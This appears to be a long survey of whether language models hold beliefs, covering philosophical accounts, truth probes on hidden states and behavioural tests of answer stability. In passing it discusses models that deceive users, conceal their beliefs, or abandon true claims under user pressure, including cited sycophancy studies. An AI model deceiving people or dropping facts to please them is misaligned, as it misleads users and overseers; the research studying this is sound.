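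Reliabilists such as Dretske still require belief for knowledge. If nothing inside a language model is a belief, on their view it knows nothing, however accurate it is. An ability theorist could say that it knows a great deal, but on most other accounts a model can know something only if it can have beliefs.

### Whether predicting text rules out belief

In 2022, Shanahan doubted that a bare language model knows facts, because it only predicts text. It does the same thing whether the prompt is factual ("The first person to walk on the Moon was"), fictional ("After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to") or from a nursery rhyme ("Twinkle twinkle"). Shanahan argued that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", for example, but "twinkle twinkle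 little" doesn't state a fact to know. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, not humans who had true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. In the same way, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, where a system that represents some physics can predict the next word more easily.

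This reply succeeds against the claim that a text predictor could not have beliefs but, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, it does not show that any model has them. Shanahan has since disowned the claim that a text predictor could not have them. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that "does not really know" was meant as advice about when the word "know" is appropriate, and that the earlier paper was not meant to dismiss such systems as "just" next-token predictors.

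Hofweber and colleagues raise a subtler objection, which applies even if models represent the world. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagination has no such standard, so it is not a mistake to imagine being head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. During pre-training, a model's internal states serve to help predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world that predicted the text well would serve that purpose perfectly. On this view, even an accurate picture of the world inside a base model is not a belief.

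Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can turn a language model's internal states into beliefs, because rewarding truthful answers can give those states the function of being truthful. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text chosen for being true, though not on text that merely happens to be true. They admit that human raters can reward only what they take to be true, which may be too loose a connection to the truth.

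A pattern could therefore become a belief mainly because of why the developers continued training. Dretske could accept this more easily than a functionalist could, though the two views might often agree in practice. For example, several of Laubrock's base models encoded whether negated statements were true but used this information in their answers only after post-training, so both views could count the encoding as a belief only from then on.

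### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for what a representationalist should look for inside a model. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the claims a probe classifies as true should mostly be true, at least on subjects where the model ought to be right. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect accuracy about free will or the future of the economy. Someone interpreting an unknown language would likewise start with claims such as whether there are chairs in the room. One candidate for belief, identified by Azaria and Mitchell's probe, failed the accuracy requirement. The probe got over 80% of a set of common facts right, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is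 not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent, including across rewordings of the same claim. If a probe finds strong belief in "Seven is larger than two" but strong disbelief in "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", no one can say what the model believes about the two numbers. The representation should also cover combinations, so if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should cover the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system should not hold that it is both even and odd. Coherence is not enough for belief, because a probe could pick up a representation of what most Westerners believe, which may also be fairly coherent, instead of what the model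 believes.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a representation should work across subjects. A representation fails this test if it marks true claims about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities. It also fails if it uses the same direction for both subjects but with opposite signs, so that "true" for numbers looks like "false" for cities.

Use again requires that the representation affect what the model says. For example, a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain might recommend the umbrella. Researchers could then alter the pattern that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella however they alter the pattern, and nothing else changes either, the pattern fails the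 test.

A model can use a belief without saying it. A model whose goal was to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs, since it is easier to mislead someone about the way to Burundi if you know where Burundi is. The effect of a belief on an answer therefore depends on what else the model is doing, which makes use hard to test.

The case for uniformity seems weaker than the case for the other requirements. A model that tracked truth in one way for numbers and in another for cities would be harder to interpret, but it would not obviously have fewer beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. A representationalist could therefore drop uniformity without giving up representationalism.

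### Representations without stable actions

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models have representations than that they have beliefs. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: carrying information about the world, causing the system's behaviour, taking part in sensible reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising from a process of selection. One of their examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Probes could identify from its hidden states which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The philosopher David Chalmers adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when researchers changed the pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white one,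 the model made moves that suited a white tile.

Goldstein and Levinstein, though, hold that a believer also needs stable dispositions to act. Some language models control robot arms, and coding agents can break a large task into steps, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. The objection that language models only produce text is therefore no longer convincing. It is natural to say that a coding agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

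They doubt this for three reasons. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Each session typically starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones, so the agent does not build up a lasting set of beliefs. Training, hidden instructions and the user's requests may also pull its behaviour in different directions.

They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, since a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by telling different people different things, including things it does not believe. But this reply treats inconsistent answers as evidence of lying, when they could equally be evidence that the model has no belief. The reply therefore needs independent evidence of what the model believes.

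Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists can settle whether a language model has beliefs more easily than interpretationists can, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. This seems too optimistic because, as they also point out, a representation that does not guide behaviour in a stable way may not be a belief even on a representational account.

### Attributing belief from behaviour

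Interpretationists do not need a theory of a model's internal workings to judge whether it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what follows for language models if interpretationism is true. For them, beliefs explain behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances and are easy to work out. It is a poor explanation of an apple's fall to say that it wants to reach the ground, because there is no independent way to tell when the apple will want this. Saying that someone buys coffee because they want some is a much better explanation. It predicts, for example, that they will stop after several cups but may want more the next day.

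Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model says that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Someone could in principle explain these answers from the model's parameters, but nobody could do it in their head. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about professors. Even if the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer who treats this as a belief can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu contradict each other badly enough, explaining them by its beliefs no longer works. If this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would say that the model has no beliefs.

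Lederman and Mahowald also describe a result that is hard to explain if models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nothing in the training data used it for him. The reference is easy to explain if the model intended to refer to him, but otherwise we need a new account of how the name came to refer to anyone.

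They do not argue that interpretationism is true, so their case for belief is conditional. They also say that interpretationism lets us deny beliefs to ELIZA, an early chatbot, because treating it as a look-up table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does. Block's imaginary machine makes no mistakes within its hour, so an interpretationist cannot deny it beliefs for the same reason. Actual models are somewhere between the two. Smolin and Wilder found that attributing beliefs predicts the behaviour of highly capable models well, but is not necessarily useful for early ones.

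None of this requires the model to be conscious. Schwitzgebel's full account of belief includes conscious experience, but Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, "belief*", to avoid the question of consciousness. Someone who leaves experience out of the stereotype can still judge a model by what it says, infers and plans. Adopting belief* is a choice about how to use a word, and it lets people who disagree about machine consciousness agree about what a model believes*. It also removes Schwitzgebel's easiest ground for denying that Block's machine has beliefs.

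Hofweber and colleagues suggest a way to measure how strongly a model believes something from its answers alone. They ask it whether P is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and do the same for all the ways it might disagree. If these totals are $a$ and $d$, the model's degree of belief in P is

$$\mathrm{cr}(P) = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

Suppose a model has a 54% chance of agreeing, a 6% chance of disagreeing and a 40% chance of avoiding the question. Its degree of belief is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. Dividing by the total keeps evasive answers from looking like doubt. If the only possible answers are YES and NO and the temperature is 1, this number depends only on the logit margin $m$:

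$$\mathrm{cr}(P) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88. Hofweber and colleagues point out that this method measures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It would also assign a high degree of belief to any model that answers YES to everything, so using it assumes that the model has beliefs to measure.

### Thought logs and the problem of acceptance

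Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that uses the computational facts about a model to list its propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. While a model played chess, the log might record that it has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move.

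An account of what a model believes has to identify propositions, not just active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It also has to identify the model's attitude to each proposition, since believing that a war has started is different from wanting one to start. Chalmers would determine what a state represents from what it carries information about and how the model uses it. He is willing to replace belief with a broader notion that doesn't require a mind, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it.

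No such logger exists, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Probes usually look for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, so they miss unexpected beliefs. They can suggest that a model represents something as true, but it is not obvious how to extend them to its goals. Sparse autoencoders break hidden states down into millions of features and can find unexpected ones, but the features mostly correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. The reasoning a model writes before answering is in whole sentences, but it may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A complete log may also be impossible because tacit beliefs are endless, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes.

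Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model could distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept during a trial that a client is innocent, draw conclusions from that, keep the rest of the case consistent with it and act on it. Outside court, the same barrister might not rely on the client's innocence.

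An acceptance can therefore meet much the same criteria as a belief. It is even accurate if the client is innocent. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances. A belief stays much the same from one context to another and responds to evidence, whereas an acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Suppose an operator tells a model to assume that a company's database is up to date. The model does so throughout a conversation, and a probe classifies "the database is up to date" as true. This could be belief or acceptance, and it would help to see what the model does when an error would have serious consequences, or when it finds a record that is clearly old. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour across many realistic settings, and use tools that examine the model's internals as part of that work.

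Friedman and Duede are right that a probe trained in one setting can't make this distinction. But researchers could also run probes in many settings and see whether the reading changes with the stakes or only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede correctly say that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, but good behavioural tests are hard to design too. Their argument shows that researchers need to vary the context, but it is less clear that behaviour must come first. Behavioural tests can also miss the distinction, because a barrister who never left the courtroom would behave exactly like someone who believed the case they were arguing.

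### Whose belief it is

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to when someone says that it believes something. It could be the trained network, a single conversation with it, or the character it plays.

If the network itself is what has beliefs, then Chalmers suggests, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, that its standing beliefs would be in its parameters and its occurrent beliefs in its hidden states. Shanahan is willing to talk about knowledge encoded in a bare network, but thinks it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. He thinks "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can look into a pot, find it empty, and change what they say and do. By that standard, the word fits a chatbot better than a bare network, and it fits better still if the system can see images, search the web or move a robot's arm.

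The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. This is a problem for attributing beliefs to the network, since its parameters usually stay fixed after training. But if a user says that a bridge is closed, the model can plan other routes for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to show that models can change their minds within a conversation, even though the change doesn't last beyond it.

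This suggests that the believer might be the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this as a way to deal with instability. If someone asks a model for a poem on Monday and plays chess with it on Tuesday, there may be two agents with different goals. Contradictory answers about Burundi in two conversations would then be like a disagreement between two people. But no inconsistency between conversations could then count against attributing beliefs. The attributions would also be less useful for prediction, since we could infer nothing about one conversation's beliefs from another's. That seems wrong for facts like the location of Burundi, which every conversation draws from the same parameters, but reasonable for the closed bridge, which was mentioned in only one of them.

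The character, or persona, is another candidate for the believer. In Shanahan's original example, the program inserts a hidden passage before Alice's question that describes the chatbot, BOT, as "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". If the passage had described BOT as hopeless at geography, a good text predictor might well have continued with Uganda. BOT would then seem to believe that Uganda lies south of Rwanda, as a character in a play believes things. The network itself would be unchanged, and would answer correctly once someone changed the passage. A probe might find the right answer in the network's hidden states even while BOT was giving the wrong one. Anyone who took the probe and the answers to be about the same believer would wrongly conclude that BOT, a character described as bad at geography, was lying.

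## Behavioural tests of whether answers form a stable pattern

Dispositionalists and interpretationists attribute a belief to a model based on a pattern in its behaviour, so they need more than one answer as evidence. A model that says Burundi lies south of Rwanda may have learned some geography, but it may also have guessed, picked up a cue from the wording, or completed a sentence that appeared many times in its training data.

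A discriminating query is a question or task that a system with the fact would handle differently from a system without it. How much a correct answer shows depends on how often each kind of system would give it. Suppose a model that knows the map gets such questions right 95% of the time. If the question is whether Burundi lies north or south of Rwanda, a model that knows nothing is right half the time, so a correct answer is only 1.9 times as likely from the model that knows the map. "Which country lies south of Rwanda?" has more possible answers, but a model that had learned only which four countries border Rwanda, perhaps because their names often occur together, would still be right a quarter of the time, so the ratio would be only 3.8.

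The options in multiple-choice questions provide extra cues to the answer. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker can pick the soda can without seeing the question, because it is the only drink or because the other options suggest a question about recycling. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models saw only the options for a set of school science questions. They had worked out the missing question in 83% of the cases they got right and 9% of those they got wrong. Answering this way takes some knowledge, but probably less than answering without the options.

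### Five kinds of query

A dispositional test needs several kinds of query, because each helps to rule out a different way of being right without having the belief.

| Query | Example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which country do you enter if you drive south out of Rwanda? | A memorised phrase |
| Reversal | Which country lies north of Burundi? | A link that works in only one direction |
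| Consequence | Which is closer to Uganda, Kigali or Bujumbura? | An answer with no connection to anything else |
| Use in a task | Plan a drive from Kigali to Bujumbura. | An answer that matters only in quizzes |
| Challenge | Are you sure it isn't Uganda? | An answer the model drops at the first objection |

Tests of a claim's consequences are especially useful when nobody has written those consequences down, because the model then has to work them out. For example, a model that had really come to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity should also get planetary orbits wrong.

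Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, defined knowledge using paraphrase and reversal. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote four questions about each, two in the original direction and two reversed. They count a model as knowing a fact if more than half of its gradable answers to each question are right. This test is strict, since a model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would count as knowing only 81% of the facts. On Schwitzgebel's account, a model that passes three of the four would still mostly fit the pattern.

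In 104 comparisons across 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions worded closely to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions. Models' probability estimates are less stable. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that a model's answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Changing the prompt's description of scoring shifted the answers by about 0.12, hardly more than the noise, although the shift was 0.22 for the Llama model they tested. A tester therefore has to repeat each prompt before attributing a change in answers to the wording.

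### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report the best-known failure of a reversal test in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. In one, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Models that learned sentences in this order could not generalise to the reverse, which here meant naming the director when given the film. This looked like good evidence that models learn strings of words and not facts, because a person who believes that Barrington directed the film will normally name either one when given the other.

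Later work traced reversal failures to word order in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested word order separately from the meaning of inverse relations such as "husband" and "wife". Models understood the inverses, and the failures largely disappeared when the training data contained both orders. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing only the data.

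The problem still exists in a milder form. Calderon and colleagues found that when GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, so models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

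For a dispositionalist, a model that can name the film when asked about Barrington, but cannot name Barrington when asked about the film, only partly believes that she directed it. This failure gives little reason to doubt a model's belief about Burundi, because its training data presumably mentioned that fact in both orders. A tester also has to check that the reversed question is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Oslo is a city" does not tell anyone which city a questioner has in mind.

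### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether answers hang together on questions where the truth is uncertain. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey;
- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf, given the transcript so far;
- whether the average outcome of a social science experiment is higher in one condition than in the other.

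Nine models each received 16 separate prompts about each case. In three, they had to estimate how likely the event was, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, they had to make a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 set terms for the decision in three equivalent ways. For example, the terms could be a rule to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least one third, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening. Anyone trying to get the best expected result should choose the same way in all three.

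Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. If *p* is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each prompt has its own fitted values of α and β, with β constrained to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes. The switch happens where the right-hand side is zero.

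Suppose α is 2.08 and β is 3 for the prompt with the one-third rule (these values are invented). The right-hand side is zero when *z* is one third, so the model switches there, as the rule requires. For a patient with a *z* of 0.5, the last term is zero, the right-hand side is 2.08, and the model recommends screening 89% of the time. For a patient with a *z* of 0.2, the right-hand side is −2.08 and the model recommends screening 11% of the time. Now suppose α is 0 when the same model considers the equivalent bet. It then switches at a *z* of 0.5 and accepts the bet on the first patient only half the time, even though the bet gains half a point on average. The model would have the same belief in both cases but act on it differently because of the framing.

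Smolin and Wilder tested the idea by fitting these values on some cases and making predictions on new ones. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUC to answers with more than two possible values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. *The MASK Benchmark* reports a similar trend, with larger models passing more checks of whether their stated beliefs are consistent. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference to Smolin and Wilder's results.

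For the strongest models, the predictions also worked on framings and domains left out of the fitting. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, as in the invented example, but the strongest mostly did not. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

An interpretationist should find this persuasive, since one number and a sensible rule predict a wide range of choices. A dispositionalist would learn less from it, because every prompt contained the full case and all 16 were about the same unknown. A short program that calculated kidney risk from age, diabetes and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold would do perfectly on the medical prompts, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. Wilder agrees in a blog post that predictability is not enough, and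 adds that the predictions must come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational. The program arguably meets that condition too, within its one task. It would help to include prompts about the consequences of a judgement, such as asking what else the model expects to find in a patient it has just judged likely to be ill.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a model's degree of belief stays the same while it reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so answers that followed the same piece were more alike than answers that followed different ones.

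Answers from one branch still helped predict decisions in another, though usually less well than answers from the same branch. This suggests that the trained network gives a model a starting opinion about a case, which can then shift in each conversation.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar within a single piece of reasoning. They interrupted a model navigating a small maze and forced it to choose a direction immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. A tester who asks too early may therefore record an answer that the model will soon change.

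### Answers under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for claims that a model would not give up. They tested five that seem as secure as any: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. A user denied one of these and kept pressing without offering evidence about the claim itself. The user might say that the model was only repeating its training data, ask it to trust a friend, complain about its way of arguing, or use its earlier concessions against it. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

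All eight models available in October 2025 abandoned the claims, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship, but the researchers eventually found an argument that worked on each of them. These arguments often began by getting the model to admit that it could not check its own training. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the claims were not core beliefs under the conditions they tested.

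This is weaker evidence against ordinary belief. A claim counted as lost if the model gave way in any of five runs, so a model with an independent 10% chance of giving way in each run would lose the claim 41% of the time. The study does not report how often models gave way, and nobody tried the same script on people. Some prompts were also close to orders, such as a demand to state the falsehood plainly and without caveats. The researchers excluded replies that a model openly framed as hypothetical, but they accept that a model could answer hypothetically without saying so.

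Under more ordinary pressure, recent models hold on to facts very well. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, had a user push a wrong answer for three turns on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about established facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles. Most of the puzzle cases involved puzzles the models could not solve in the first place, so they were not lost beliefs. Models gave in 35.5% of the time on those puzzles and 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could solve. Very small models are much less steady. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that two of them replaced correct trivia answers with wrong ones in over 40% of challenges.

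A changed answer can also be an improvement, so a test that counts every change as instability would penalise a model for correcting itself. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not their answers were right. One small model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. With the higher limit it also abandoned more of its right answers, 14% instead of 8%, but its accuracy rose by almost six points overall.

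Confidence alone does not determine which answers survive a challenge. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. This makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They used probes to estimate how well each belief held up alongside others that the model did not reject. In 83% of their comparisons among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more when challenged.

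### When a failure has an excuse

Not every wrong answer counts against a belief. A model that says "Florida" when asked what lies south of Georgia has probably misread the question, and should do better once the user mentions the Caucasus. A refusal shows little either way, so Calderon and colleagues left unattempted answers out of their scores. A wrong answer can also result from the model's instructions or role. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) told models to treat the user's input as absolutely authoritative, stated that the official language of the Finnish town of Nykarleby is Spanish, and then asked for the town's official language. A model that replies "Spanish" may only be following the instruction.

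Such excuses are legitimate, but with enough of them anyone could defend any claim about what a model believes. Suppose a model answers "Uganda" however it is asked which country lies south of Rwanda, and sends every driver there. Someone could still insist that the model believes the answer is Burundi and is joking. Wilder points out that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. A claim about what a model believes predicts nothing if no answer could count against it.

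Schwitzgebel's rough guide is to consider whether the failure would spread to other situations, and this can be tested. If an excuse is correct, the failure should stop when the excusing condition goes away. If a model was only playing along when it said that the Earth is flat, it should still treat the Earth as round when the same user asks for help with a real flight plan. If it has changed its mind, the plan should change too. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world in which ships fade into haze instead of sinking below the horizon, but that fits either explanation.

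Testers should also decide in advance which excuses to allow, and apply the same standard to successes. If they excuse a wrong answer because of an instruction in the prompt, they should also not count a right answer that the prompt supplied. Leaving out awkward cases can also skew the results. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 of a model's answers. They lost almost none for the GPT-5.6 models, but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If those were the cases that confused it most, its score overstates how coherent its answers were.

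### What behaviour alone cannot separate

A model that turns down a good bet may think the event unlikely, or it may dislike risk. Offering it more bets at different odds and asking it to state a probability makes it easier to tell which, but only if it reports its probabilities sincerely, which a model that perfectly conceals its beliefs would not do.

In three of the maze failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. A bad move can come from a wrong belief about the maze, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on belief and preference. The correct report makes a wrong belief less likely, but it came from a separate query, so the model might have been right about the wall when asked and wrong when it moved. Two models could also agree on every query while computing their answers quite differently.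 A strict dispositionalist would still say they have the same beliefs, but a representationalist would have to examine their internal workings before saying so.

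## Reading truth from hidden states and testing whether it is used

To find out whether a model has a belief in the representational sense, researchers usually start by training a probe to find an internal pattern that differs between true and false statements. They then alter the pattern to see whether the model's output changes. They usually find such a pattern, but less often find that altering it changes the output.

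### Building a truth probe

To train a probe to read truth from hidden states, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop in every layer, because that position can draw on the whole sentence. They then trained one probe per layer on 70% of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

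The simplest kind of probe needs only two averages. Researchers average the hidden states of the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result, $v$, is a truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. To score a new hidden state $h$, the probe subtracts the average $\mu$ of all the training states from $h$, multiplies each number in the difference by the matching number in $v$, and adds the products. The probe classifies the statement as true if the score is above zero.

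Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the method is the same with two. Suppose a model produced these invented states:

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | True | (2, 3) |
| Oslo is in Norway | True | (1, 3) |
| Lima is in Norway | False | (−1, −4) |
| Oslo is in Peru | False | (−2, −2) |

The states of the true statements average (1.5, 3) and those of the false ones average (−1.5, −3), so $v$ is (3, 6). The average of all four states is zero, so the score is three times a state's first number plus six times its second. If "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" has the state (1, 1), it scores 9, and if "Burundi lies north of Rwanda" has the state (−1, −1), it scores −9. The probe classifies both correctly, though a real test needs hundreds of sentences.

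A logistic probe instead looks for the weights $w$ that make the known labels most probable, where

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

With weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the probe would give "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" a score of 0.9 and a 71% probability of being true. These weights point in the same direction as $v$, but the two methods often give different directions, because a logistic probe also depends on how the states spread out around their averages. Because these four points are so easy to separate, larger weights always bring the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and training would keep increasing the weights forever. Researchers prevent this with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation.

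The choice between difference-of-means and logistic probes matters less in larger models. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), difference-of-means probes did worse than logistic ones on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but about as well on the 13- and 70-billion versions. More complicated probes aren't obviously better. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also tried small neural networks, which did worse than logistic regression.

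### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first truth probes for language models, a small neural network trained on sentences without negations. It did badly on negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein added some negated sentences to its training data, but it still failed on other negated sentences.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number marks whether a statement is true, and the second marks whether the things it names go together, as Lima and Peru do. In affirmative sentences the two numbers always agree, and a probe trained on such sentences relies mostly on the second because it varies more. Adding "not" makes the numbers disagree. "Burundi does not lie north of Rwanda" is true but might have the state (1, −3), which scores −15. "Burundi does not lie south of Rwanda" is false but might have the state (−1,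 3), which scores 15. The probe labels the true statement false and the false one true, although the first number still marks both correctly.

Training on both affirmative and negated sentences would fix this. If the negated training sentences averaged (1.5, −3) when true and (−1.5, 3) when false, combining them with the affirmative ones would cancel out the second number. The new direction would be (3, 0), which classifies all the Burundi sentences correctly.

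Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that truth directions often carried over from one subject to another. A probe trained on comparisons between numbers was 97% accurate on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists much worse results from the same work. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was 75% accurate on their negations in one Llama-2 model and 37% accurate in a larger one. When the training data included negated city statements, accuracy on negated translations was 96% and 99% in the two models.

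### How the layer and the task change the result

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the negation problem depends on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, their probes were almost perfect on new city statements. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative sentences also handled negated ones well.

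Poulis and colleagues compared two directions, one that separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. This probably reflects the order of the computation, since a model has to compute whether Paris is in Australia before it can compute whether "Paris is not in Australia" is true. Bürger and colleagues had earlier concluded that truth takes up two dimensions, but they focused on layer 12, where this computation seems to be only partly complete.

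A probe's failure at one layer and its success on plain statements are therefore weak evidence about whether a model represents truth.

Probes performed worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these claims reached an AUC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. True and false statements involving several steps of arithmetic were also hard to separate, and in many cases they overlapped even along the best direction the researchers could find. The harder statements were also longer, so length may be part of the problem.

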